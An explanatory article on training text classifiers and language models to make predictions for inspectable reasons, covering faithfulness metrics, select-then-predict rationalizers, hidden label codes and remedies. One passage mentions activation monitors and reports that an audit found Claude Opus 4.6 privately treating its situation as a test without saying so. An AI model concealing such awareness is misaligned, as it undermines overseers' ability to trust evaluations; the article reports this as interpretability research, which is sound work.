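# Training Language Models to Make Predictions for Reasons People Can Inspect

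## What does it mean to train a model to have inspectable reasons?

Training a model to have inspectable reasons means changing how a neural network learns so that people can find out what a prediction depended on and recognise those reasons as good ones. Ordinary training rewards a network for right answers, however it reaches them. Researchers have tried methods for training inspectable reasons on small programs that sort film reviews and on language models with billions of parameters.

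A neural text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. Layers of arithmetic combine these lists into one score per label, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training finds good values for the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, which are called parameters.

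For each text in a set with known correct labels, the training program computes the task loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.10 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program then uses calculus to find how a small increase in each parameter would change the loss. It moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times.

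A language model is trained by the same procedure, with the next token of a text in place of the label. Its task loss is the average of −log p over all positions in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Engineers often turn a language model trained on a large body of text into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples. Many of the experiments on inspectable reasons do this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

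### Same answer, different reasons

*Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) shows explanations of two classifiers with similar architectures, A and B, for the sentence "It becomes gimmicky instead of compelling". Both correctly labelled the sentence negative, but "gimmicky" was among the three words that mattered most to B's prediction and not among the top three for A's.

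Suppose A relied on the word "becomes". Reviewers often complain that a film becomes tedious or repetitive, so in a collection of reviews the word will tend to appear with negative labels. It is then a shortcut, a pattern that goes with the right label in the training data but is not a good reason for it. Test reviews usually come from the same source as the training reviews, so the shortcut works there too, and A can score exactly as well as B. The two models differ on a sentence like "The second half becomes magnificent", which A is liable to label negative.

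Accuracy counts correct labels, and the task loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. Neither measures which words the model based its prediction on, so training to lower the loss does not favor B over A. Many parameter settings fit the same data equally well, and random starting values can determine which one training reaches. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) review earlier findings that equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations for the same input.

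Chen and Ji give more pairs of this kind, from longer film reviews. In each pair, both models predict the correct label. The most important words for the ordinarily trained models include "plot", "of" and "to", while those for models trained with Chen and Ji's method are words of praise or blame. Over the whole collection, the three most important words for an ordinarily trained BERT were "live", "butcher" and "thrilling". Chen and Ji selected these examples, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

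### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose someone highlights one word of the sentence as the explanation for a "negative" label. We can judge the highlight by its faithfulness or its plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers keep confusing. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model's prediction depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice means how closely it matches the reasons they would give themselves.

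For classifier B, a highlight on "gimmicky" is both faithful and plausible. The same highlight on A's prediction would be just as plausible, because readers would still understand the sentence the same way, but it would be a false account of A. A highlight on "becomes" would be faithful to A, but most readers would find it silly.

Developers can easily produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful without meaning to. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which an extra component, trained on justifications that people wrote, writes a justification for the model's decision. The component learns what people find reasonable to say about a text, but its output need not reflect the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case in a courtroom, because a judge who is given a sensible-looking explanation with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may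 take it for the model's actual grounds.

The split also shows up in measurements. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each answer. People agreed fairly well on what to mark, with Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, between 0.62 and 0.85 on the six datasets where the team reports it. The team then took one trained network per dataset and ranked its input tokens in several ways. One used attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to a combined representation. Another used LIME, a tool that hides various words and records how the prediction changes. Attention matched the human markings better on five of the seven datasets, but deleting LIME's top tokens reduced the network's confidence more on all seven. Each comparison used the same network and predictions, so the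 ranking closer to the human markings was often the poorer guide to what the network used.

Training a model to give faithful explanations is different from training it to give plausible ones. A faithful explanation of A exposes its reliance on "becomes", which is useful even though the reason is bad, because somebody can then repair the classifier. Making the reason itself a good one requires changing A. A method that raised plausibility alone might teach A to display "gimmicky" while its predictions still depended on "becomes", which would leave the reader worse off than having no explanation. The aim is a faithful explanation that also turns out to be plausible, since only then does the model use the sensible reason it displays.

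Jacovi and Goldberg add that human judgement can show only whether an explanation is plausible. People cannot tell by looking whether a highlight is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so there will always be some input on which it misleads.

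### Measuring what a prediction depended on

If people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, they can instead test it by changing the text and recording how the model's confidence changes. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures of this kind for a rationale, the part of the input given as the reason for a prediction. We write p for the probability that the model gives to the label it originally predicted.

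comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

A higher comprehensiveness score is better, because removing the words that mattered should make the model less confident in its prediction. Sufficiency should be low, since those words should be enough by themselves. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a higher score means a less sufficient rationale. Both measures can be negative, and negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident after the words given as its reason were removed.

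With invented probabilities for "negative", the two classifiers might come out like this:

| Classifier and rationale | Full text | Without rationale | Rationale alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, "gimmicky" | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A, "gimmicky" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| A, "becomes" | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The middle row exposes the plausible but unfaithful highlight. Without "gimmicky", A is almost as sure as before, and with "gimmicky" alone it is close to a coin toss. The bottom row scores nearly as well as the top one, although "becomes" is a poor reason to call a review negative. Both measures concern faithfulness only, and plausibility needs a separate comparison with words that people marked. (A sentence with holes in it is also unlike the text a model trained on, so part of any drop may come from the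 oddness of the input.)

Many explanation methods give an attribution, a score for how much each word contributed, rather than a rationale, so someone has to decide how many of the top words count. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, makes the result depend less on any single cut-off. It is the average of the total loss of confidence at each stage as words are deleted from the top of the ranking downwards. If deleting "gimmicky" lowers B's confidence by 0.55, and deleting "instead" as well brings the total loss to 0.75, the average is 0.65. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens as their stages, and compute a version for sufficiency in the same way. Chen and Ji use the name for something simpler, the average loss of confidence over the test texts after deleting the top five words.

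Their results illustrate the claim that a model's accuracy does not determine its reasons. On SST-2, a benchmark of sentences from film reviews, an ordinarily trained BERT classified 92.25% of the test sentences correctly, and a BERT trained with their method classified 92.26% correctly. Deleting the five words that LIME ranked highest lowered the ordinary model's confidence by an average of 35.9 percentage points and the other model's by 46.9. With SampleShapley, which also works by varying the input, the drops were 43.2 and 50.4 points.

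The gap shows that two equally accurate models can differ a good deal in how much of their confidence a short list of words accounts for. It doesn't necessarily mean that the ordinary BERT had bad reasons. That model may have spread its reliance over more words, or LIME may have been worse at finding the words that mattered. The test is also less informative on very short texts. The two BERT models scored almost the same on a set of questions averaging ten words, where deleting five words removes most of the content however the words are ranked.

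### Explaining a finished model or training for reasons

LIME and SampleShapley produce post-hoc explanations, which are computed for a finished model that was not trained to provide them. For the running example, LIME would make many copies of the sentence with different words missing, collect the classifier's prediction for each, and fit a simple weighted sum that approximates those predictions. It would then return the weights as the explanation.

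Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish built-in from post-hoc explanations by whether the model uses the readable part to compute its prediction. LIME's weights are post-hoc, because changing them would not affect the classifier. If a classifier has to pass every prediction through a layer of named concepts, the explanation is built in, and changing a concept changes the output. The distinction is less sharp in practice. Training can also change which words a standard network relies on without adding any readable part, and a tool like LIME is then still needed to identify those words, as it was in Chen and Ji's experiments.

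Madsen and colleagues argue against relying on post-hoc tools alone, because each tool depends on an assumption about the model's structure. Deleting a word is informative only if the model responds sensibly to text with a word missing, and a model that was never trained on such text may be extrapolating. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property, such as grammatical number, in a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Other researchers have even trained probes that recovered linguistic properties from randomised representations. Sparse autoencoders, which re-describe activations as combinations of a few learned features, can learn different features when retrained from another random start. They argue that these problems arise because the ordinary training objective concerns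 only prediction, so training never had to create the structures that post-hoc methods try to recover.

They also argue that even a perfect post-hoc explanation describes only the one model that training happened to produce. Running the same recipe again may produce classifier A instead of B, with the same accuracy but different reasons for its predictions.

The argument shows that post-hoc methods are not guaranteed to succeed, though Madsen and colleagues grant that each of them can in principle. Experiments have to settle whether readable structure forms without a term in the loss to encourage it, and recent work at the company Goodfire suggests that a fair amount does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that individual neurons in ordinary language models are sparse (important on few inputs), that short descriptions capture them, and that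 researchers can predict when they fire. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own mechanisms are legible building blocks and that most neurons are now understandable in models of up to trillions of parameters. If this holds up, it weakens the claim that post-hoc methods have nothing to find. It does less for the other half of the goal, because A could contain an easily understood neuron for "becomes".

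Post-hoc tools also have a large practical advantage, because they work on existing models without retraining them or reducing their accuracy. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic now directs its interpretability research towards present-day safety work, including investigations of why its models misbehaved and monitors that inspect a model's internal activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a text description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented its situation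 as a test without saying so. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar turn towards practical problems by Google DeepMind's team.

Built-in reasons should not be trusted automatically either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, which several researchers treated as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness. Madsen and colleagues say their own guarantee covers only the particular attributions a model was designed to support and does not make every neuron understandable.

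### The general objective

The usual way to train for reasons is to extend the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × interpretability loss

The interpretability loss is a number that falls as the model's reasons become more visible or more sensible, by some measure that the training program can compute at every step. The weight λ sets how much this loss matters relative to correct prediction. When λ = 0, training is ordinary. A very large λ would favour a model that scores very well on this measure but predicts poorly. Some methods add several such terms with separate weights, and the weights may change during training.

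A and B both give "negative" a probability of 0.95, so they have the same task loss, about 0.05. If the interpretability loss is the share of attribution that falls on words no person marked as evidence, it might be 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. With λ = 0.5, the total loss is then 0.45 for A and 0.10 for B. Minimizing the total loss therefore favors moving from A towards B, which minimizing the task loss alone does not.

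Not every method takes this form. Madsen and colleagues point out that one can also change the training data, for instance by adding concept labels, or change the architecture so that predictions must pass through a readable part. An extra loss term is often useful in those cases too, because the model may otherwise learn to bypass the readable part or encode unrelated information in it.

If the extra term only compares the displayed highlight with the words that people marked, A can reduce it by learning to display "gimmicky" without changing how it classifies. To prevent this, the highlight has to affect the prediction, and the most direct way to ensure that is to let the classifier read only the highlighted words.

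## Can a model be made to choose its evidence before it decides?

A select-then-predict model splits classification between two neural networks. The selector picks a few words from the whole text, and the predictor assigns a label using only those words. If classifier A were built this way, it could not display "gimmicky" while relying on "becomes", because its predictor would never receive "becomes". *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design for neural text classifiers, and most later methods are variations on it.

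Lei and colleagues trained both networks together on texts and labels, without giving the selector examples of good evidence. They required only that the rationale be short, consist of phrases rather than scattered words, and be enough for an accurate prediction.

### A loss that rewards short rationales

The selector computes a probability of keeping each word. A random draw with these probabilities produces the mask, a row of ones and zeros, and the predictor receives the words marked 1. The training program then computes

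total loss = task loss + λ₁ × kept words + λ₂ × switches

where a switch is a place at which a kept word borders a dropped one. If zₜ is the mask value of word t, the two penalties are λ₁ Σ zₜ and λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|. Lei and colleagues predicted star ratings, so their task loss was the squared error rather than the negative logarithm that is usual for labels.

Here are the penalties for some masks of "It becomes gimmicky instead of compelling", with both weights set to 0.01:

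| Kept words | Mask | Kept | Switches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| gimmicky | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.03 |
| gimmicky, compelling | 0 0 1 0 0 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |
| gimmicky instead of compelling | 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.05 |
| whole sentence | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.06 |

The penalty for the four-word phrase is no larger than for the two scattered words. Suppose the predictor gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 from "gimmicky" alone and 0.95 from the phrase, for task losses of 0.105 and 0.051. Adding the penalties brings the totals to 0.135 and 0.101, so training favours the phrase. Raising both weights to 0.05 brings the totals to 0.255 and 0.301, so training favours the single word. The weights determine how long the rationales are, and developers have to find good values by trial. The empty mask has no penalty, but a predictor without words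 can only guess, which gives a task loss of 0.69 when two labels are equally common.

This balance is hard to maintain in practice. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that jointly trained models tended to drift towards keeping either all of the words or none. Many later papers replace the first penalty with one based on how far the share of words kept is from a target, such as 10%.

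### Training through a yes-or-no mask

The random draw interferes with ordinary training, which relies on measuring how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. Suppose the selector gives "gimmicky" a keep probability of 0.60 and the draw is "keep". A small parameter change might raise the probability to 0.61, but the draw is still "keep", so the predictor receives the same words and the loss stays the same. The slope is therefore zero whether or not keeping the word helped.

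The average loss over all possible masks does change smoothly with the probabilities. However, a text of n words has 2ⁿ masks, which comes to 64 for the six-word sentence and about 4 × 10⁴³ for a 145-word review. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled a few masks per text and estimated the slope with REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning. It uses the identity

slope of the average loss = average of (loss × slope of log p(z))

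where p(z) is the probability of drawing mask z.

Suppose the selector keeps a word with probability 0.5, and the total loss is 0.1 with the word and 0.7 without it. If the selector turns a raw score s into a probability with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the slope of log p with respect to s is 0.5 for "keep" and −0.5 for "drop". Multiplying each loss by its slope gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for "keep" and 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35 for "drop". Their average, −0.15, is the exact slope of the expected loss, so gradient descent should raise s and make "keep" more likely. But a single sample gives either 0.05 or −0.35, and a step based on 0.05 would lower s.

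With over a hundred words, the estimates vary far more. Jain and colleagues trained Lei's design on sentences from film reviews, using five random starting points. Across the five runs, the score for correct labels ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 (macro F1, which averages over the labels and has a maximum of 1).

Gumbel-softmax avoids this scatter by separating the randomness from the parameters. The program draws a number u between 0 and 1 and computes

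mask value = σ((s + log(u/(1 − u))) / τ)

where σ is the same S-shaped function and τ is a setting called the temperature. With s = 0.4 and u = 0.7, the value is 0.78 at τ = 1 and above 0.9999 at τ = 0.1. For any fixed u it varies smoothly with s, so ordinary gradients reach the selector. The drawback is that 0.78 is not a yes or a no, and a word multiplied by 0.05 still reaches the predictor. The "straight-through" version, which *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses, rounds the value to 0 or 1 when computing the prediction but takes the slope of the unrounded value. This makes the selection strict at the price of a slope that is slightly wrong.

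Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, designed a distribution called HardKuma that produces exact zeros and ones and still has usable slopes. For each word, the selector supplies two positive numbers, a and b, and the program computes a mask value in four steps:

1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
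3. Stretch the range with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
4. Replace any t below 0 with 0, and any t above 1 with 1.

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of 0.1 gives 0, a draw of 0.5 gives 0.575 and a draw of 0.9 gives 1. About 16% of draws give exactly 0 and 21% exactly 1, and other values of a and b can move almost all draws to one end. Only an exact 0 removes a word. Because the chance of an exact 0 has a simple formula, the program can compute the expected number of kept words without sampling. It can then adjust the penalty's weight until the model keeps the share of text the developer asked for.

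### What the selectors kept

Lei and colleagues tested the design on reviews from a beer website, where people give separate star ratings for appearance, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). The ratings are strongly correlated (0.64 on average), so a remark about taste can predict the rating for smell. To reduce this shortcut, the researchers selected 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect whose ratings diverged more than usual. In another 994 reviews, people had marked which sentences concern each aspect. Precision is the share of kept words that fall inside the marked sentences.

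| Method | Appearance (13–14% of words kept) | Smell (7%) | Palate (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Words with the highest attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Lei and colleagues, sampled masks | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Bastings and colleagues, HardKuma | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

The predicted ratings were nearly as accurate as those of a network that received the full text. In a second test, which involved finding similar questions in a technical help forum, retrieval was slightly better with 12% of the words than with the full question body (54.6 against 53.0 in mean average precision), presumably because the selector dropped distracting detail. The loss of accuracy was clearer on film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. HardKuma classified 45.8% correctly from about 40% of the words, against 47.4% for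 a network with the full text and 42.2% for sampled masks.

The beer precision figures are less impressive than they look. Any word in the right sentence counts as correct, even "the", so the figures show that the selector found the right topic, not that it found the reviewer's opinion. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) also points out that the reviews often cover each aspect in a single sentence with a clear verdict, which makes the task fairly easy.

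Even if the rationale is poor, the design guarantees that the predictor cannot use a word with a mask value of 0, however complicated the predictor is. No post-hoc explanation offers this guarantee, because an ordinary classifier computes with every word, including those that a tool like LIME ranks last. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not explain why the selector chose the words it kept, or how the predictor used them. The selector is an ordinary neural network with access to the full text, so a dropped word can still influence which other words it keeps.

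### The private code

That indirect influence leads to the design's main failure. Yu and colleagues illustrate it with a selector that keeps only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then label every text correctly by checking which position was kept. The rationale is sufficient and as short as possible, but it doesn't explain the label. The selector works out the label from the full text before choosing a word, and its choice only signals that label to the predictor.

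Trained models do this too. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a beer review that complains of "stale cereal grains". The selector kept only a hyphen from the review, and the predictor correctly labelled the aroma negative. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives a hand-picked example in which a full stop came to mean "positive". These rationales are faithful in the narrow sense that the predictor did depend on the hyphen or the full stop, but they are worthless as reasons for liking or disliking a beer.

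Accuracy does not reveal the problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues deliberately created a code by first training the selector to keep or drop a review's opening token depending on the review's label. They then trained the selector and predictor together as usual on palate ratings. They measured how well the rationales overlapped with the human markings using F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of marked words that the selector kept). In the most skewed run, the model labelled 87.6% of the test reviews correctly, but its rationales scored only 8.8 out of 100. Without the first training step, the figures were 90.0% and 65.5.

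A code can form by accident because the two networks start out untrained. Early in training, the selector's choices are close to arbitrary, and the predictor fits whatever patterns they happen to contain. The selector then gets a lower loss for reproducing those patterns, which strengthens them. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the predictor learns too quickly relative to the selector. They got the best rationales by setting the predictor's learning rate, which controls the size of its training steps, to about a fifth of the selector's.

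### How selection creates a shortcut in clean data

Liu, Niu and colleagues explain why cleaning the dataset does not prevent this. Suppose a collection has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and every review contains a full stop, so the full stop doesn't help predict the label. Now suppose a half-trained selector happens to keep a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones. Of the 80 fragments that contain a full stop, 75% come from positive reviews. The predictor receives only the selected fragments, so the full stop becomes a useful clue.

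In their notation, a trivial pattern T is independent of the label Y in the data, so P(Y | T) = P(Y). But the predictor learns from P(Y | T, g), where g is the current selector, and this probability can differ from P(Y). Earlier papers treated P(Y | T) and P(Y | T, g) as the same. They aimed to find the rationale Z with the greatest mutual information with the label, I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z), meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about Y. However, training estimates this quantity from fragments that the selector has already filtered, so an uninformative word can appear highly informative.

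Liu, Niu and colleagues tested how readily a predictor picks up such clues. They trained a selector on the length and continuity penalties alone, so it kept an essentially random 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, close to a predictor trained on full reviews. But when the full-review predictor was given the same fragments, it got only about 58% right. The researchers conclude that the fragments held very little real sentiment, so the predictor trained on them must have relied on meaningless patterns.

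The two percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. The full-text predictor had never trained on fragments, so some of its errors may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than missing evidence. In a related check on appearance ratings, Yu and colleagues found that a classifier trained on a random 10% of the words reached 65.7% accuracy on test reviews, against 87.6% with the full text, so random fragments do contain some sentiment. The 95% is also a training score. Liu, Niu and colleagues report that the predictor trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised a good deal of its training data. The selector in this experiment had no incentive to signal the label, so the result concerns only the predictor's half of the problem. It shows that a predictor can fit fragments very well without finding good evidence in them, and so can give the selector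 misleading feedback.

### Training against an attacker

As a remedy, Liu, Niu and colleagues propose adding a third network, the attacker, which also selects words from the text. It is trained to select words that lead the predictor to the wrong label. A successful attack is a sign that the predictor relies on a code. For example, if a full stop has come to mean "positive", the attacker can easily find one in a negative review and flip the prediction. An attack will often fail when the predictor depends on real praise, because many negative reviews contain none.

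For two labels, training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the attacker to minimise loss(wrong label, prediction from the attacker's words).
2. Adjust the selector and predictor to minimise loss(true label, prediction from the selector's words), and adjust the predictor alone to minimise loss(50/50, prediction from the attacker's words).

The last term trains the predictor to treat the attacker's words as uninformative. Once a full stop no longer produces a confident prediction, the selector gains less from keeping it.

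An obvious worry is that many negative reviews do contain some praise, which the attacker can pick out, so that the predictor unlearns genuine evidence. Liu, Niu and colleagues answer with a short calculation. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a favourable phrase and P₂ the share of negative reviews that do. If the selector keeps the phrase in the positive reviews and the attacker keeps it in the negative ones, the predictor's probability of "positive" for that phrase settles at

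1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

This probability equals 1 if the phrase never occurs in negative reviews and 0.75 if it is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Favourable phrases should be at least as common in positive reviews, so the probability does not fall below 0.75.

The same formula shows a limit of the method, because it applies whether or not the phrase is real evidence. A full stop that occurs in every review has P₁ = P₂ and would also settle at 0.75. So the extra term does not rule out a code, but gives it a lower reward than evidence that is rare in reviews with the opposite label. The method relies on the selector moving towards the higher reward.

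In the experiments the selector mostly did. Against ordinary select-then-predict models the attacker succeeded very often, which suggests that codes are common even when nobody plants them. After training with the extra term its success rate was about 50%, no better than chance. The rationales also improved in all nine beer settings. These are the F1 scores for overlap with human markings, before and after adding the attacker:

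| Aspect | About 10% of words kept | About 20% | About 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 48.8 → 57.8 | 72.1 → 76.2 | 65.7 → 73.3 |
| Aroma | 63.7 → 66.6 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 52.0 → 57.0 |
| Palate | 58.7 → 62.0 | 58.8 → 59.7 | 41.5 → 43.7 |

Gains on three sets of hotel reviews ranged from 4.6 to 13.6 points. Each text result comes from a single random starting point, so the size of any one gain is uncertain, though chance alone is unlikely to produce twelve improvements out of twelve. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly in most settings.

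Even the improved scores leave a large gap. Most of these runs used small recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. With BERT as the underlying network and 10% of the words kept, the best combination scored only 33.6 on appearance, 40.5 on aroma and 33.3 on palate. This is surprising because BERT is a much better classifier. A more capable network may be better at exploiting codes. Jain and colleagues suggest that these methods may also disrupt a network like BERT by replacing dropped words with zeros.

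### Other ways to stop the code

Yu and colleagues had attacked the same problem in 2019 from the side of the rejected words. If the selector sends a coded message, it leaves the real evidence behind. They therefore trained a second predictor to guess the label from everything the selector had dropped, and added this penalty to the selector's loss:

max(L − Lᶜ + h, 0)

Here L is the loss of the main predictor, Lᶜ is the loss of the predictor that gets the rejected words, and h is a required margin. Suppose h = 0.5 and L = 0.1. If the rejected words predict the label equally well, the penalty is 0.5. If the second predictor does little better than guessing, with Lᶜ = 0.65, the penalty is zero.

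The benefit was clearest for a selector that first predicted the label from the full text and then used that label to help choose words. Such a selector could encode the label in its choice of words. On beer appearance, with 10% of the words kept, accuracy without the extra predictor was 87.1%, but the precision of the rationales was only 68.4%. With the extra predictor, accuracy was 86.2% and precision was 85.7%. Yu and colleagues also showed people only the rejected words of reviews about appearance. Participants said they could not tell the sentiment in 54.0% of cases, up from 43.5% for Lei's original design.

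A network could still label 73.6% of these reviews correctly from the words the selector had dropped. The penalty also pushes the selector to include every useful clue in the rationale, whether or not it is a good reason. When the task was to identify how "software" relates to "company", the selector also kept the unrelated word "loans". Yu and colleagues suspect that such words happen to correlate with the labels in that dataset. The penalty also doesn't ensure that the predictor uses the evidence it receives. A rationale could contain both the real reasons and a full stop that signals the label, and the predictor could rely on the full stop.

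Liu, Wang and colleagues used a simpler design. Their selector and predictor share one encoder, which turns words into lists of numbers, and differ only in their final layers. Because the encoder has to process full reviews for the selector, it cannot specialise in the quirks of early fragments, and the predictor can no longer learn much faster than the selector. Overlap with human markings rose from 72.3 to 82.8 on appearance and from 58.1 to 73.4 on aroma, but only from 65.5 to 67.0 on palate. In the sabotage experiment, the shared encoder scored 51.0, compared with 8.8 for the ordinary design. The researchers also prove that the predictor must give the same output for all uninformative rationales, but the proof assumes a model that has fitted the data perfectly. Adding the attacker raised this model's scores further in every beer and hotel setting, which suggests that some codes survive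 in practice.

Some of the remaining mistakes don't involve codes. In one hotel review, the model supported a correct rating for cleanliness with praise for the breakfast and the friendly staff, neither of which is about cleanliness.

FRESH, the method of Jain and colleagues, avoids the feedback loop by training the two parts separately. An ordinary classifier first learns the task from full texts. Next, an attribution method scores each word, and a simple rule keeps either the highest-scoring words or the best continuous passage. A second classifier then learns to make the final prediction from the kept words alone, so the scores need not be faithful to the first classifier.

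Training this way is also much more stable. On the film-review sentences where Lei's design ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, FRESH stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The table gives the average score for correct labels (macro F1 again) for the best version of each method, all built on BERT-type models:

| Task and share of words kept | Full text | Lei's design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
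| News topics, 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials, 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Long film reviews, 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage, 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Compared with using the full text, performance drops a little on long documents and a lot on short sentences, where removing 80% of the words leaves only three or four. The choice of attribution method also affects performance. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports that a FRESH classifier using the DeepLift attribution method slightly outscored the full-text model on Yelp reviews, 97.1 to 96.9.

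Jain and colleagues also asked people to label texts from the kept words. On long film reviews, people were right 92% of the time with FRESH's passages and 84% with random passages of the same length. On questions about a passage, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH's selections, 65% with random ones, and 87% with rationales marked by people. So on the harder task, FRESH's selections helped people hardly more than random ones, although the classifier did almost as well with FRESH's selections as with the full text.

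Separate training removes the reward for inventing a code, but some information about the label can still leak. The first classifier has in effect made its decision before the attribution method scores any words, and the scores may follow different patterns for positive and negative texts, which the second classifier can learn. The argument about P(Y | T, g) also applies here, with the scoring rule in place of g, though nothing in FRESH makes the effect grow over time.

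### Shortcuts that were already in the data

The repairs so far deal with clues that selection creates, whereas *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) deals with clues already in the data. A selector trained to explain ratings for smell may keep a sentence about palate, because beers that smell good usually taste good. The sentence does predict the rating, so maximising mutual information does not penalise the selector for keeping it.

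The paper's example has three yes-or-no clues to the smell rating: the remark about smell, the reviewer's overall verdict and the remark about palate. Each agrees with the rating 90% of the time, so they are equally informative. In a hypothetical second group of reviews, say of another brand, 60% of the remarks about smell are favourable instead of 50%. A favourable remark about smell still implies a good rating with probability 0.90, because it reflects the actual cause of the rating. The probability rises to 0.926 for a favourable overall verdict and 0.912 for a favourable remark about palate. The paper calls these groups environments, and the good reason is the one whose relation to the label stays the same across them.

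To find such reasons, Chang and colleagues train two predictors on the same rationale and tell only one of them which environment a review comes from. The selector minimises

Lᵢ + λ h(Lᵢ − Lₑ)

where Lᵢ is the loss of the predictor without this information, Lₑ is the loss of the predictor that has it, and h is a function that grows with the gap. If knowing the brand improves the prediction, the rationale has a different meaning for different brands, and the selector pays a penalty. In tests on review datasets with known false correlations, the method was better at avoiding them and agreed more closely with human judgement than selection by mutual information.

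The method needs environments that differ in the right way. If smell, palate and overall verdict had the same distribution for every brand, the comparison would reveal nothing. The method also doesn't protect against a private code. A full stop that means "positive" for every brand passes the test, because once the code reveals the label, knowing the brand doesn't improve the prediction. Conversely, the attacker of Liu, Niu and colleagues targets words that are uninformative in the original data, so it would miss a palate remark that truly predicts the smell rating. A developer worried about both failures would have to combine the methods.

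In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) judge a rationale by the size of the internal representation it produces in the network's final layer, rather than by the usual criterion of how well it predicts the label. They treat this size as an indication of how much of the input the network uses. *Learn from A Rationalist* keeps the usual criterion but has a small model learn from a larger model's rationales, so that an untrained predictor is not the only guide for the small model's selector. Other methods replace the word-count penalty with a limit on information, or supply human-marked rationales during training.

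### Selection with large language models

A large language model can quote its evidence without special training, but it may not have selected that evidence before deciding. Liu, Niu and colleagues compared their small networks with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model from 2024, which they fine-tuned on the labels. Llama's quotations scored 60.2 for overlap with human markings on beer appearance and 59.8 on aroma, while the small networks with a shared encoder and an attacker scored 82.7 and 71.2 when they kept 20% of the words. On hotel service, Llama led by 53.3 to 47.7. The comparison slightly favours the small networks, because the researchers controlled how many words those networks kept, and current language models are far stronger than Llama 3.1 8B. More importantly for this question, Llama processed the entire review and gave the label before the supporting words.

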